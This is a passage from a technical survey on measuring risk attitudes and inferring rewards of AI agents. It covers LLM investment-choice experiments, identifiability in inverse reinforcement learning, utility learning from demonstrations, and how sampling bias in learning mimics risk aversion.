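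The fitted quadratic utility peaks at x = 1/(2β), which for Ministral is a return of 44%. Above that, it treats higher returns as worse, although an investment with a standard deviation of 55% would often return more than that. The descriptions give only a mean and a standard deviation, so the experiment also can't test the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom or detect probability weighting.

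The models did well on several tests of consistency. When one investment had a higher return and less risk, every model favoured it. Choices were also transitive in at least 94% of the sets of three that allowed a test, for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku (86%).

The models did much worse when an irrelevant feature of the question changed. Adding a third investment that was worse than both originals should not change the odds of choosing one original over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4 (31B). If the odds had shifted equally on every question, a score of 0.12 would mean that they changed about fifteenfold.

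In Buchanan and Foster's data, an option's position also affected choices, and not only between identical options, where they say the bias would have no economic consequence. Across the open models, position alone decided none of the choices with a dominant option, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between options of nearly equal utility. Letting four models reason before answering increased the average position bias in every case.

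The wording of the question changed β. The researchers rewrote the prompt to present the same investments in a compact table and in neutral sentences.

| Model | β with the main wording | β with a compact table | β with neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

It is reasonable to say that Gemma has a risk attitude in this task. Llama's estimate ranges from clear risk aversion to near neutrality depending on the prompt, so a single β describes it only for a particular prompt. Llama's preferences were also weak. Under the main wording, the fitted utility gives it at most about a 73% chance of choosing the better option, even in the most lopsided trade-offs on the grid. Wang and colleagues could predict the same instruction-tuned model's lottery choices with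 94% accuracy, so its consistency also depends on the task.

Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on models with a known β. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose according to a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated β from new questions and got 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their reported standard errors put both slightly outside. The estimation errors are still small compared with the differences between models, and far smaller than the changes caused by rewording the question. For models like Llama and Ministral, asking more questions with the same wording would make the estimate of β more precise, but no more applicable to other wordings.

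## Recovering reward and risk attitude from multi-step behaviour

Choice tests need an agent that will choose between gambles on request. Many trained agents instead move through a maze, control a machine or play a game, where each action changes the options they face next. In inverse reinforcement learning, an engineer records what such an agent does in each situation and looks for a reward that would explain it. This is harder than analysing single gambles, because the agent may take an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to. But multi-step behaviour also provides new evidence, because an agent's preferences about when payoffs arrive can show whether its reward or its utility is curved.

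### The usual assumptions

A multi-step task has states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions available in each. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. In tasks with no fixed end, a reward t steps ahead usually counts γ^t times as much towards the return as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the policy and the transition probabilities as known and looks for a reward function that would lead an agent to this policy. This reward function may differ from the one in the training code.

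*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost. In general, optimal behaviour reveals very little about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the agent does. Cao and colleagues point out that finding a reward that reproduces the agent's current behaviour is often not enough, because predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment may require knowing the specific reward it pursues.

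Most methods also assume that the agent maximises its expected return, which makes it risk-neutral in reward. In a one-step task, this assumption doesn't restrict the agent's utility function, provided the reward can be any function of the payoff. An agent with utility √x for a payoff x behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent whose reward is √x. Over several steps the two can behave differently, because the first agent's utility is the square root of the total payoff, while the second agent's return is the sum of the square roots of the payoffs at each step.

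### What random choices reveal about reward

Behaviour is more informative if the agent chooses partly at random, following the softmax rule, because the choice frequencies then show how much better one action is than another, as in the logistic model of choice noise. Under this rule, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and λ controls the amount of randomness. This is the best policy for an agent that gets a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are.

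Economists explain the same choice probabilities differently. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent adds a random bonus, hidden from observers, to each action's value and takes the action with the highest total. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with the right distribution of bonuses, the two models predict the same behaviour in multi-step tasks, as Buchanan and Foster proved for single answers. An engineer therefore can't tell from states and actions alone whether the agent's randomness is deliberate.

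Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let V(s) be the value of the state to the agent. The softmax rule implies that λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')],

where f is the reward and s' is the next state. The engineer knows everything on the right except V. The first theorem of Cao and colleagues is that behaviour in a single environment says nothing about V. For every way of assigning a number to each state, the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its state values.

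Suppose a task has two rooms, north and south. At each step, the agent chooses which room to be in next, and the move always succeeds. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9, and let the agent choose south 90% of the time from either room. The table gives three reward functions that produce this policy. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, so the table uses constants that keep the numbers simple.

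| Reward function | North to north | North to south | South to south | South to north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for choosing south | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Pays for being in the south | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Pays for leaving the north, charges for returning | 1.00 | 12.20 | 2.20 | −9.00 |

The first agent values both rooms equally, the second values the south 2.44 more than the north, and the third values the north 10 more than the south. The third still chooses south, because the large reward for leaving the north compensates for ending up in a less valuable room.

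Apart from the constants, the three rewards differ by potential shaping. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and every move earns an extra reward equal to γ times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential. Over a long path, the discounted extras cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they never favour one path over another. Andrew Ng and co-authors showed in 1999 that such shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Cao and colleagues add that, for a softmax agent in a fixed environment, no other change to the reward leaves the policy the same.

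Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The two-room task has four rewards, but the policy provides only two independent probabilities, one per room, so two numbers remain free, also one per room. The formula also assumes that the engineer knows λ. If λ is unknown, the scale of the rewards is free as well, because doubling λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to tasks with continuous states and actions. It also makes a second source of ambiguity explicit. The reward can take any value in situations the agent has no chance of reaching, since no observed action depends on it.

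### Adding a second environment

The three reward functions predict different behaviour if the engineer trains a copy of the agent with a different discount factor or if the task has a last step.

| Reward function | Chance of choosing south, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | Last step of a finite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for choosing south | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pays for being in the south | 90% | 77% | 50% |
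| Pays for leaving the north, charges for returning | 90% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

A lower discount factor gives less weight to the value of the next room, and on the last step that value drops out altogether.

The second theorem of Cao and colleagues covers any two softmax agents that share a reward but have different discount factors or transitions. Each policy fixes the reward up to potential shaping in its own environment. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, ambiguity remains when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new reward function. If only constant potentials can do this, the two policies together fix the reward up to an added constant, provided some reward fits both.

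Checking this condition means solving a set of linear equations, one for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. The two-room task meets the condition for any two different discount factors above zero. A task never meets it if actions don't affect the next state, because a reward the agent gets in a room regardless of its action then can't affect any choice, and no change of discount factor will reveal it.

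Even when the condition holds, the environments need to differ enough. If the second discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the reward for being in the south predicts that the agent will choose south 89.8% of the time instead of 90%. Detecting that difference takes tens of thousands of observations. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

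*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several experts that share a reward. Researchers who study people or animals have to find such experts, but an engineer can train them by keeping the reward code the same and changing the discount factor or the transitions. The paper's theorem still applies only if each trained agent ends up close to the softmax policy for its environment.

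A single finite task can also be enough, if the reward doesn't change over time and the engineer knows the reward for the final state. Cao and colleagues show that this works in a task without chance if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves. A task of d + 1 moves then determines the reward up to a constant. For the two rooms, two moves are enough. The engineer has to observe many short runs instead of one long one, because the policy depends on how many moves are left.

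### Separating a curved reward from a curved utility

The softmax agent maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness, so none of this concerns risk attitude. Suppose instead that the agent converts each payoff x into a reward r(x), adds up the rewards and maximises the expected value of a utility U of the total. Its choices in a one-step task reveal only the combined function U(r(x)), but its choices in a two-step task can reveal r and U separately.

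Suppose two agents choose between two streams of certain payoffs, (4, 0) and (2, 2), without discounting. One agent has a linear reward and a square-root utility over the total, so it is indifferent because both totals are 4. The other takes the square root of each payoff and adds the results. It gets √4 + √0 = 2 from (4, 0) and √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83 from (2, 2), so it prefers (2, 2).

| Reward for payoff x | Utility of total reward | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 1 or 4 | Single payoff as good as (2, 2) |
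|---|---|---|---|
| x | square root | 2.25 | 4 |
| √x | linear | 2.25 | 8 |
| √x | square | 2.5 | 8 |

The first two agents make the same choices between one-step gambles, but their preferences between the streams differ. The third looks risk-neutral in one-step gambles because its convex utility exactly cancels its concave reward. The second payoff serves the same purpose as the second good that Alaoui and Penta used to separate diminishing value from dislike of risk. It may be easier to add than a second good, because an agent trained on multi-step tasks already has preferences about later payoffs. The engineer needs to know the discount factor, because with γ = 0.9 the first agent values (2, 2) at only 3.8 and so prefers (4, 0).

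When outcomes involve no chance, an agent's choices reveal its reward but not its utility function U. If three routes through a maze have total rewards of 4, 6 and 9, an agent with any increasing U picks the third. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that every increasing U leads to the same optimal behaviour in any deterministic task, so a log of perfect runs through such a maze contains no information about risk attitude. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals a little more, but only if the engineer assumes something about the noise in its choices, as Bujold and colleagues did with their monkeys' choices between sure amounts of juice.

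### Learning a utility over the total

Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and infer U. If the reward is the payoff, U is a utility function over total payoff. They assume that U is continuous and strictly increasing, and that the agent exactly maximises the expected value of U.

Such an agent, like the earlier one with logarithmic utility, may act differently in the same state depending on what it has already collected. In their example, a person chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, after having earned either nothing or €1,000. Suppose the gamble's outcomes are equally likely and U is the square root of the person's total money. Starting from nothing, the person takes the sure €50, which has a utility of 7.07, over the gamble, which has an expected utility of 6.12. Starting from €1,000, the person takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 32.77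 and the sure option's utility is 32.40.

An engineer whose method considers only the current state will misread this agent. If the agent arrives with nothing half the time and with €1,000 half the time, the engineer will see each action equally often and conclude that the agent is indifferent. The engineer should also check whether the agent's inputs reveal its running total. Without that information, the agent can't adapt to the total, even if doing so would increase its expected utility. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task in which ignoring the total lowers utility by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 4.

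The observed policy rarely fixes U, because any increasing function that makes the policy optimal is a possible answer. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that both explain the agent's behaviour in one task can have no optimal policy in common in a task with different transitions or a different reward. The functions −exp(−x) and −1/x are a simple case, since they imply the same choice about the sure 2 but different choices once every payoff rises by 10. The ambiguity also affects imitation, because a policy that is almost optimal under one possible utility can lose at least one unit of utility under another.

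Observing the agent in more environments narrows the set of possible utility functions, because U has to fit the agent's choices in all of them. If the engineer knew all the optimal deterministic policies for every possible reward and set of transitions, only one U would fit. This theorem requires at least three states, two actions and two steps. It shows that ambiguity can be eliminated in principle, but it doesn't give a finite list of environments that would be enough to eliminate it.

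The paper offers two algorithms. CATY-UL tests a candidate utility. In each environment, it estimates the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve under the candidate and subtracts what the observed policy achieves. If the sum of these shortfalls is below a chosen threshold, the candidate passes. TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility that passes:

1. It computes the best policy for its current guess at U.
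2. It compares the totals this policy earns with the totals the agent earns.
3. It lowers U at totals that the computed policy reaches more often than the agent, and raises U at totals that the agent reaches more often.
4. It adjusts the result so that U never decreases and never rises too steeply, then repeats.

The final answer is the average of all the guesses. Both algorithms round rewards to a grid, because the number of possible reward totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Halving the permitted error or doubling the number of environments multiplies the number of TRACTOR-UL iterations in the theorem's guarantee by 16.

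### What the experiment found

Lazzati and Metelli tested the model on 15 members of their lab, who described how they would play a five-move game with four levels. Players start on the second level. One action pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. Another pays twice as much but has a one-in-five chance of moving the player down a level. The third pays nothing and has a one-in-three chance of moving the player up a level. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected, which a policy based only on the level and the move number can't reproduce.

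They then measured how well each of four utility functions explained each person's policy by calculating the policy's shortfall. The shortfall is the expected utility the policy gives up, as a percentage of the best achievable under that utility function.

| Utility over total payoff | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| Measured separately for each person with one-step gambles | 22% |
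| Linear | 28% |
| Square | 45% |

The square root did best on average, but this measure favours concave functions even when no risk is involved. If someone mistakenly takes a sure 1 instead of a sure 2, the shortfall is 50% under the linear utility, 29% under the square root and 75% under the square. The same effect would turn a linear shortfall of 28% into a square-root shortfall of 15%, which is close to the reported 13%. These averages are therefore weak evidence that the participants were risk-averse.

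The individually measured utilities come from a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern procedure, in which participants stated what chance of winning €5,000 they valued as much as each of eight sure amounts. The resulting utility explained one participant's policy far better than the square root did (a shortfall of 2% against 25%) and another's far worse (76% against 28%). Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their one-step preferences to a five-step problem, and that the square root may suit this simple game but generalise poorly. For two participants, no utility had a shortfall above 1%, so we can infer almost nothing about their risk attitude from their behaviour in this game.

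### Risk attitude in the prediction error

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2019) assumes that the agent applies a curved function to its prediction errors, as in risk-sensitive Q-learning, and then makes softmax choices. The function comes from prospect theory, with one pair of parameters for the size and curvature of the response to gains and another pair for losses. The reward is again known. The method fits the parameters by gradient descent to make the observed actions as probable as possible. This is difficult because changing one parameter changes every Q-value. The paper shows that the derivatives of the Q-values satisfy their own equation, which can be solved by repeated substitution, much like the equation for the Q-values.

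The test used a small grid where moves go in the intended direction 93% of the time, with 1,000 recorded runs from each of five kinds of simulated agent, ranging from risk-seeking to strongly averse to losses. The fitted policies were close to the true ones, with a total variation distance, averaged over states, of between 0.01 and 0.05. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions. Close policies don't show that the method recovered the right parameters, because different parameters can lead to nearly the same policy.

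The two papers place risk attitude in different parts of the agent, and a few tests can show which model fits better. The next table assumes no discounting. In the second test, the final outcomes have the same probabilities whether they are decided by a single draw or by two successive draws.

| Agent | Do choices depend on the running total? | Does the number of draws matter? | (2, 2) or (4, 0)? |
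|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility of the total | yes | no | indifferent |
| Exponential utility of the total | no | no | indifferent |
| Sum of square-rooted payoffs | no | no | (2, 2) |
| Risk-sensitive Q-learning | no | yes | indifferent |

No utility over the total can reproduce the Q-learning agent's sensitivity to the number of draws.

### Can behaviour separate a planner from a reward?

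All these methods rely on an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without it. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly must then find the pair that produced it.

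Any reward function is possible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. In particular, these three pairs fit every deterministic policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for all others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for all others |

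Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help, where a pair's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward takes little extra code, so the shortest description of the policy can't be much longer than that of the simplest pair that fits it. The pairs in the table need only a few more lines than the policy, so they are among the simplest. Negating both the planner and the reward also gives a pair of nearly the same length that fits equally well, so the explanation that an agent skilfully seeks money is about as simple as the explanation that it hates money and is consistently bad at avoiding it.

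The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol description, so the proof covers only languages that can express these basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the pairs in the table. It would have to specify human biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine.

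That last part is less convincing for trained agents. A short training program and a short reward function may be the simplest description of a large network's policy. The true pair could then be about as simple as the ones in the table, but we still couldn't identify it by its simplicity.

Observing more environments eliminates some pairs. The second and third planners in the table ignore the future, so the engineer can reject them if the agent changes its policy when the same actions start leading to different states. Such tests never eliminate the negated version of the true pair, because the two negations cancel in every environment.

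The same ambiguity arose with the simple learning rules, where a Cross agent with a concave reward was indistinguishable from a fractional adjustment agent with a linear one. The "as if" definition of utility avoids this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. That is enough to predict the same agent's choices, but not if someone changes the planner or trains another agent on the inferred reward.

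### What an assumption about the planner buys

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest. In the other results, assuming only that the agent prefers a sure 4 to a sure 1 rules out the negated pair. Assuming softmax choice with known λ and γ leaves one free number per state in the reward, and adding a suitable second environment leaves only a single constant undetermined. For a trained agent, the engineer can take some of these assumptions from the training code, which nobody can do for a person.

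However, the assumptions have to be right. Suppose the agent in the two-room task gets a reward of 2.44 for being in the south and has a discount factor γ of 0.5, so it chooses south 77% of the time. An engineer who assumes that γ is 0.9 and that the reward depends only on the room will infer that the reward is 1.36 higher in the south than in the north, which is the right direction but 44% too small. Letting the reward depend on the action as well doesn't recover the true reward. Potential shaping with the wrong discount factor can't turn the inferred reward into the true one, because the agent values the two rooms differently.

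A wrong assumption can also go unnoticed until the task changes. Suppose an agent has a linear reward and a square-root utility over its total payoff. An engineer who tests it on one-step gambles and assumes it is risk-neutral in reward will infer a reward of √x for a payoff of x. This predicts every one-step choice correctly. But a new agent trained to maximise the sum of these rewards over two steps will prefer payoffs of (2, 2) to (7, 0), because 2.83 is greater than 2.65, while the original agent would prefer (7, 0) because its total payoff is higher.

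There is little evidence on how often such errors matter in practice. Ratliff and Mazumdar generated data from an agent with one prospect-theory function and fitted a slightly different one. The average distance between the fitted and true policies was 0.015, the same as when they fitted the correct function. This was an easy test, because the second function is a smoothed version of the first. Lazzati and Metelli are more concerned about misspecification, and cite a 2024 study by Skalse and Abate on how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to it. They warn that assuming risk neutrality can make an inferred reward much worse at describing or predicting behaviour.

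One alternative is to learn the planner from data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to an agent's systematic mistakes. Lazzati and Metelli note that a neural-network planner by Shah and colleagues (2019) can in principle fit any behaviour, including risk-sensitive choices, but needs many demonstrations, even across several environments. It also doesn't produce a separate utility function that the engineer could apply to a new task.

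Observing behaviour in several environments can also expose a wrong planner, because sometimes no reward fits all of it. In the two-room task, two discount factors give four observed probabilities, but the reward has only three unknowns apart from its constant, which leaves one equation as a check. For a softmax agent, the difference between the two rooms in the log-odds of choosing south must stay the same when the discount factor changes. The agent in the example chooses south 90% of the time from both rooms, so a retrained copy must also choose south equally often from both. If the copy chooses south 80% of the time from one room and 60% from the other, no reward explains both agents under the softmax assumption. This check can't detect a wrong value for either discount factor, because the discounted values of the two rooms cancel in the comparison.

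## Telling a curved utility from unfinished learning

A risk-neutral agent can refuse a good gamble because its first few tries went badly and it stopped trying. It then gets no more evidence about the gamble, so it never discovers its mistake. An engineer can fit a concave utility function to its choices, as if it were risk-averse. Seeing more payoffs from the gamble could change this agent's choices, but not those of an agent that already knows the payoffs and dislikes the risk.

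### How bad luck becomes permanent

Jerker Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) develops a formal theory of this effect. The agent chooses an option less often after poor outcomes. If early bad luck makes an option look worse than it is, the agent turns to something else and the error stays, whereas if early good luck makes it look better, the agent keeps choosing it and further payoffs correct the error. A sure payoff isn't affected, because one try reveals its value exactly.

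Suppose a risk-neutral agent compares a sure 0 with a fair gamble on +1 or −1. It starts with the gamble and drops it for good once its average payoff falls below 0. Half of these agents lose the first draw and drop the gamble with an estimate of −1, the worst possible. Another eighth win once and then lose twice, so 5/8 have dropped it after three draws. The share is 11/16 after five draws and 92% after 99, and it approaches 1 because the running total of a fair gamble eventually falls below zero.

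Denrell shows that a risk-neutral agent can learn to prefer the sure option even under an optimal learning policy. Suppose the agent has five rounds and initially considers every winning chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After one loss, its expected winning chance is 1/3, so another draw would lose a third of a point on average. With four rounds left, the chance of learning that the gamble is better than it looked adds only about 0.07 points to expected later earnings. Working backwards from the last round shows that dropping the gamble once losses outnumber wins is an optimal policy. If the gamble is in fact fair, 5/8 of these agents take the sure 0 in the fifth round. With more rounds ahead, an optimal agent would tolerate more losses before dropping the gamble, but it would still never return, because taking the sure 0 gives it no information about the gamble.

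These results are for symmetric gambles. Denrell also finds that risk-seeking behaviour can emerge if the gamble is negatively skewed, with rare large losses offsetting frequent small gains. Suppose the gamble pays +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Its mean is still 0, but after five draws 59% of agents haven't had a loss and are still gambling. Most agents keep gambling until the seventh draw. If we reverse the signs, so that the gamble usually pays −1 and occasionally +9, 90% of agents drop it after one draw.

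### A risk-neutral agent that passes for CARA

An agent that makes softmax choices never drops an option completely, but the bias remains. Suppose a Q-learning agent with a fixed step size α values a gamble at Q. Against a sure payoff s, it gambles with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ(Q − s))). Until the next draw, Q doesn't change, and the average wait for that draw is one divided by this probability, or 1 + exp(−λ(Q − s)) rounds. The agent therefore spends more time at low estimates than at high ones. Its long-run share of gambles is

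1/(1 + E[exp(−λ(Q − s))]),

where the average is over the values Q would take if the agent drew from the gamble every round. If the payoffs are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes

1/(1 + exp(−λ(μ − aσ²/2 − s))), with a = λα/(2 − α).

The term μ − aσ²/2 is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with coefficient a. In the long run, this risk-neutral agent gambles exactly as often as a CARA agent that knows the payoffs and has logistic noise on its certainty equivalents. The engineer therefore can't tell the two agents apart from choice frequencies alone, even by varying the mean, the variance and the sure payoff.

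The bias can reverse the answer to the engineer's original question. With λ = 2, a risk-neutral agent that knew the gamble's mean would choose an even chance of 1 or 4 over a sure 2 in 73% of rounds. One that learns with α = 0.5 gambles in only 45%. Longer training doesn't help, because Q keeps fluctuating as long as α is fixed. Lowering α to 0.05 raises the gambling rate to 71%.

### Sampling less instead of stopping

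Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a bias appears even if a bad first impression only reduces the number of later samples. In his example, payoffs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the payoffs a learner sees is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

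The bias arises because later payoffs dilute a high first average more than a low one. A first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 in expectation, because ten new payoffs outweigh the first two, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any payoff distribution, provided a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. In the example, the bias is also proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so it is larger for riskier options. It disappears as samples of the option itself accumulate, but a million rounds of training may include very few of them.

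Starting with a correct prior and updating by Bayes' rule only partly solves the problem. Learners' beliefs are then right on average, but most learners still underestimate the option. Denrell simulated the same sampling schedule with a payoff variance of 5 and true means drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Only half the true means were negative, but 57.7% of learners came to believe theirs was. Negative beliefs rest on fewer samples, so they stay closer to zero, and fewer but more extreme positive beliefs balance them. An engineer who counts how many copies of an agent prefer a sure 0 can therefore see apparent risk aversion even when the copies' estimates are unbiased on average.

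Learning can imitate a risk attitude even without selective sampling. *Learning Explanation of Prospect Theory* summarises Denrell's 2015 argument that a risk-neutral Bayesian learner should give extreme observations less weight when it doesn't know how reliable its observations are. Above a reference level, it should treat variable payoffs as a sign of a lower true mean, and below that level as a sign of a higher one. It then acts as if it had an S-shaped utility function. Sampling each option equally often wouldn't remove this effect, although enough data should.

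### The simulations of March and Burgos

March's 1996 simulations, which Denrell's 2007 theory builds on, used a simple bandit problem, in which an agent learns about an option only by choosing it. The learners tended to become risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. This pattern appears after one round of March's fractional adjustment rule. Suppose the learning parameter a is 0.5 and the agent is at first equally likely to choose a sure gain of 1 or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 2. After the round, the probability of choosing the gamble falls to 0.469 on average. If the payoffs are losses instead, March's separate formula for losses raises it to 0.531.

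*Learning to deal with risk* (Burgos, 2002) ran similar simulations with Roth-Erev learners and with a type of learner that Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin had studied. The two options had the same mean payoff, but one had more widely spread payoffs. On average, the learners made risk-averse choices, more so for gains than for losses. Risk-averse choices were also much more likely when one option was certain. Denrell's mechanism would explain that last result, since bad luck can put an agent off either of two risky options but not off a sure one. But a curved utility could also produce it, because replacing the safer gamble with a sure payoff widens the difference in risk.

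Neither set of simulations isolates the sampling bias, because the fractional adjustment and Roth-Erev rules are themselves risk-averse over gains. Risk aversion in such an agent may come from a curved utility, selective sampling or both. A risk-neutral rule, such as one that stores plain averages, shows the sampling bias more clearly.

### Risk attitudes that disappear from settled choices

*Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) describes an agent whose early choices are also misleading, even though it knows every option's payoff distribution and so has no sampling bias. The agent picks the option most likely to meet a target. The target may be uncertain, but its expected value is always the running average of the agent's past payoffs, including an arbitrary starting value.

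At any moment, this agent maximises expected utility, with u(x) equal to the probability that a payoff of x meets the target. Suppose one option averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, another averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and both are normally distributed. With a known target of 0, the agent prefers the safer option. It switches to the riskier one once the target passes 1.75, which takes about seven rounds of typical payoffs. An observer who tested the agent's choices only in the first few rounds would correctly detect risk aversion but wrongly predict its later choices.

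DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that, with symmetric payoffs and a mild extra condition, the target converges to the highest mean available. If the target is below that mean, only options with means above the target have a better than even chance of meeting it, so the agent picks one of those and the target rises on average. If the target is above every mean, it falls. When it equals the highest mean, only the options with that mean have an even chance of meeting it, so the agent makes the risk-neutral choice, even though its utility function may still be S-shaped around the target.

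The proof depends on symmetry. In one of DellaVigna and LiCalzi's counterexamples, option Z pays −1 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, while option X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The agent's target settles at 0. X meets that target half the time and Z only one time in ten, so the agent then always picks X. DellaVigna and LiCalzi call this a risk-averse choice, but that can't be right. Z has a higher mean, 0.1, and a much narrower spread, and every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would choose it.

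### Five diagnostic tests

Showing the agent the payoffs of options it didn't choose removes the sampling bias directly, because the agent then updates every estimate in every round. The next table compares two agents choosing between a sure 0 and a fair gamble on ±1. One averages payoffs, and the other averages the CARA utility −exp(−x). In the first row, the agents permanently stop choosing the gamble once it looks worse than the sure 0, but in the other rows they keep learning about it and can choose it again.

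| What the agent sees | Risk-neutral agents preferring the sure 0 | CARA agents preferring the sure 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of chosen options, 5 rounds | 69% | 91% |
| All payoffs, 5 rounds | 50% | 81% |
| All payoffs, 21 rounds | 50% | 99% |

Both agents gamble more at first when they see all the payoffs, so an increase in risk-taking doesn't prove that an agent is risk-neutral. The engineer should look at where the preference settles after many rounds. Denrell's 2007 model also implies that information about forgone payoffs increases risk-taking, which he describes as consistent with experiments at the time.

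If the training code can't show forgone payoffs, the engineer can force exploration. A fixed schedule works best because the number of samples then doesn't depend on luck. After 99 forced draws of the fair gamble, exactly half of the risk-neutral agents have a negative average. Occasional random choices are less effective. If the agent picks at random in 10% of rounds, it draws the gamble in 95% of rounds when its estimate is above 0 but in only 5% when it is below. About 81% of agents will then prefer the sure 0 at any moment late in training. Their estimates still approach 0, so they would eventually accept a gamble with a slightly higher mean. Test gambles should therefore pay a little more on average than the sure option.

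These two tests suit agents that store estimates. The Cross rule stores only choice probabilities, and forcing a choice upsets the balance of updates that makes the rule impartial, so slower learning is a better check for it.

Longer training helps only if the agent keeps sampling the gamble and its estimate can converge. It increases the apparent risk aversion of an agent that never returns to a dropped option, and has no effect on that of the softmax agent with a fixed α. A persistent preference for the sure option is therefore inconclusive. If the preference fades, unfinished learning is a likely cause, but so is a rule like the original Roth-Erev rule, which produces real risk aversion that diminishes with training.

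Early in training, comparing gambles with opposite skew can distinguish a curved utility from unfinished learning. An agent that knows the payoffs and has a concave utility refuses both of the skewed gambles described earlier, but it dislikes the rare loss more. For example, a CARA agent with b = 0.2 values the gamble with a rare loss of 9 at −1.47 and the gamble with a rare gain of 9 at −0.55. Agents that drop gambles after bad luck are more likely to avoid the rare gain. After five draws, 90% of them have dropped that gamble, while 41% have dropped the one with the rare loss. This difference shrinks once most agents have experienced the rare loss. For the softmax agent it eventually reverses, because a single large loss can keep the agent away for a long time.

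Comparing training runs that differ only in their random seeds shows how much of a preference comes from luck. Suppose the gamble on ±1 wins 60% of the time, for a mean of 0.2. Among agents that drop gambles for good, two thirds will eventually abandon this one, and the rest will gamble forever. An engineer who pooled the runs would see a majority for the sure 0 and infer a CARA coefficient above 0.41. But if the agents had such a coefficient and knew the payoffs, nearly all would take the sure 0. A lasting split between agents that each choose consistently suggests that early luck decided the outcome.

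### Evidence from neural networks

There is little evidence on whether this bias affects modern agents. *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, an early study of small networks by Niv, Joel and colleagues, used simulated evolution to find learning rules for artificial bumblebees foraging for nectar. The bees became risk-averse, which the researchers attributed to changes in how much the bees explored.

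*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) has the closest example in deep reinforcement learning. The team trained agents with memory to play 20-round games with one sure option and one normally distributed option. The payoffs changed from game to game, so the agents had to learn them while playing. One agent's training objective was risk-neutral, but its choices in the last round were slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues believe random exploration during training caused this, but they didn't test it.

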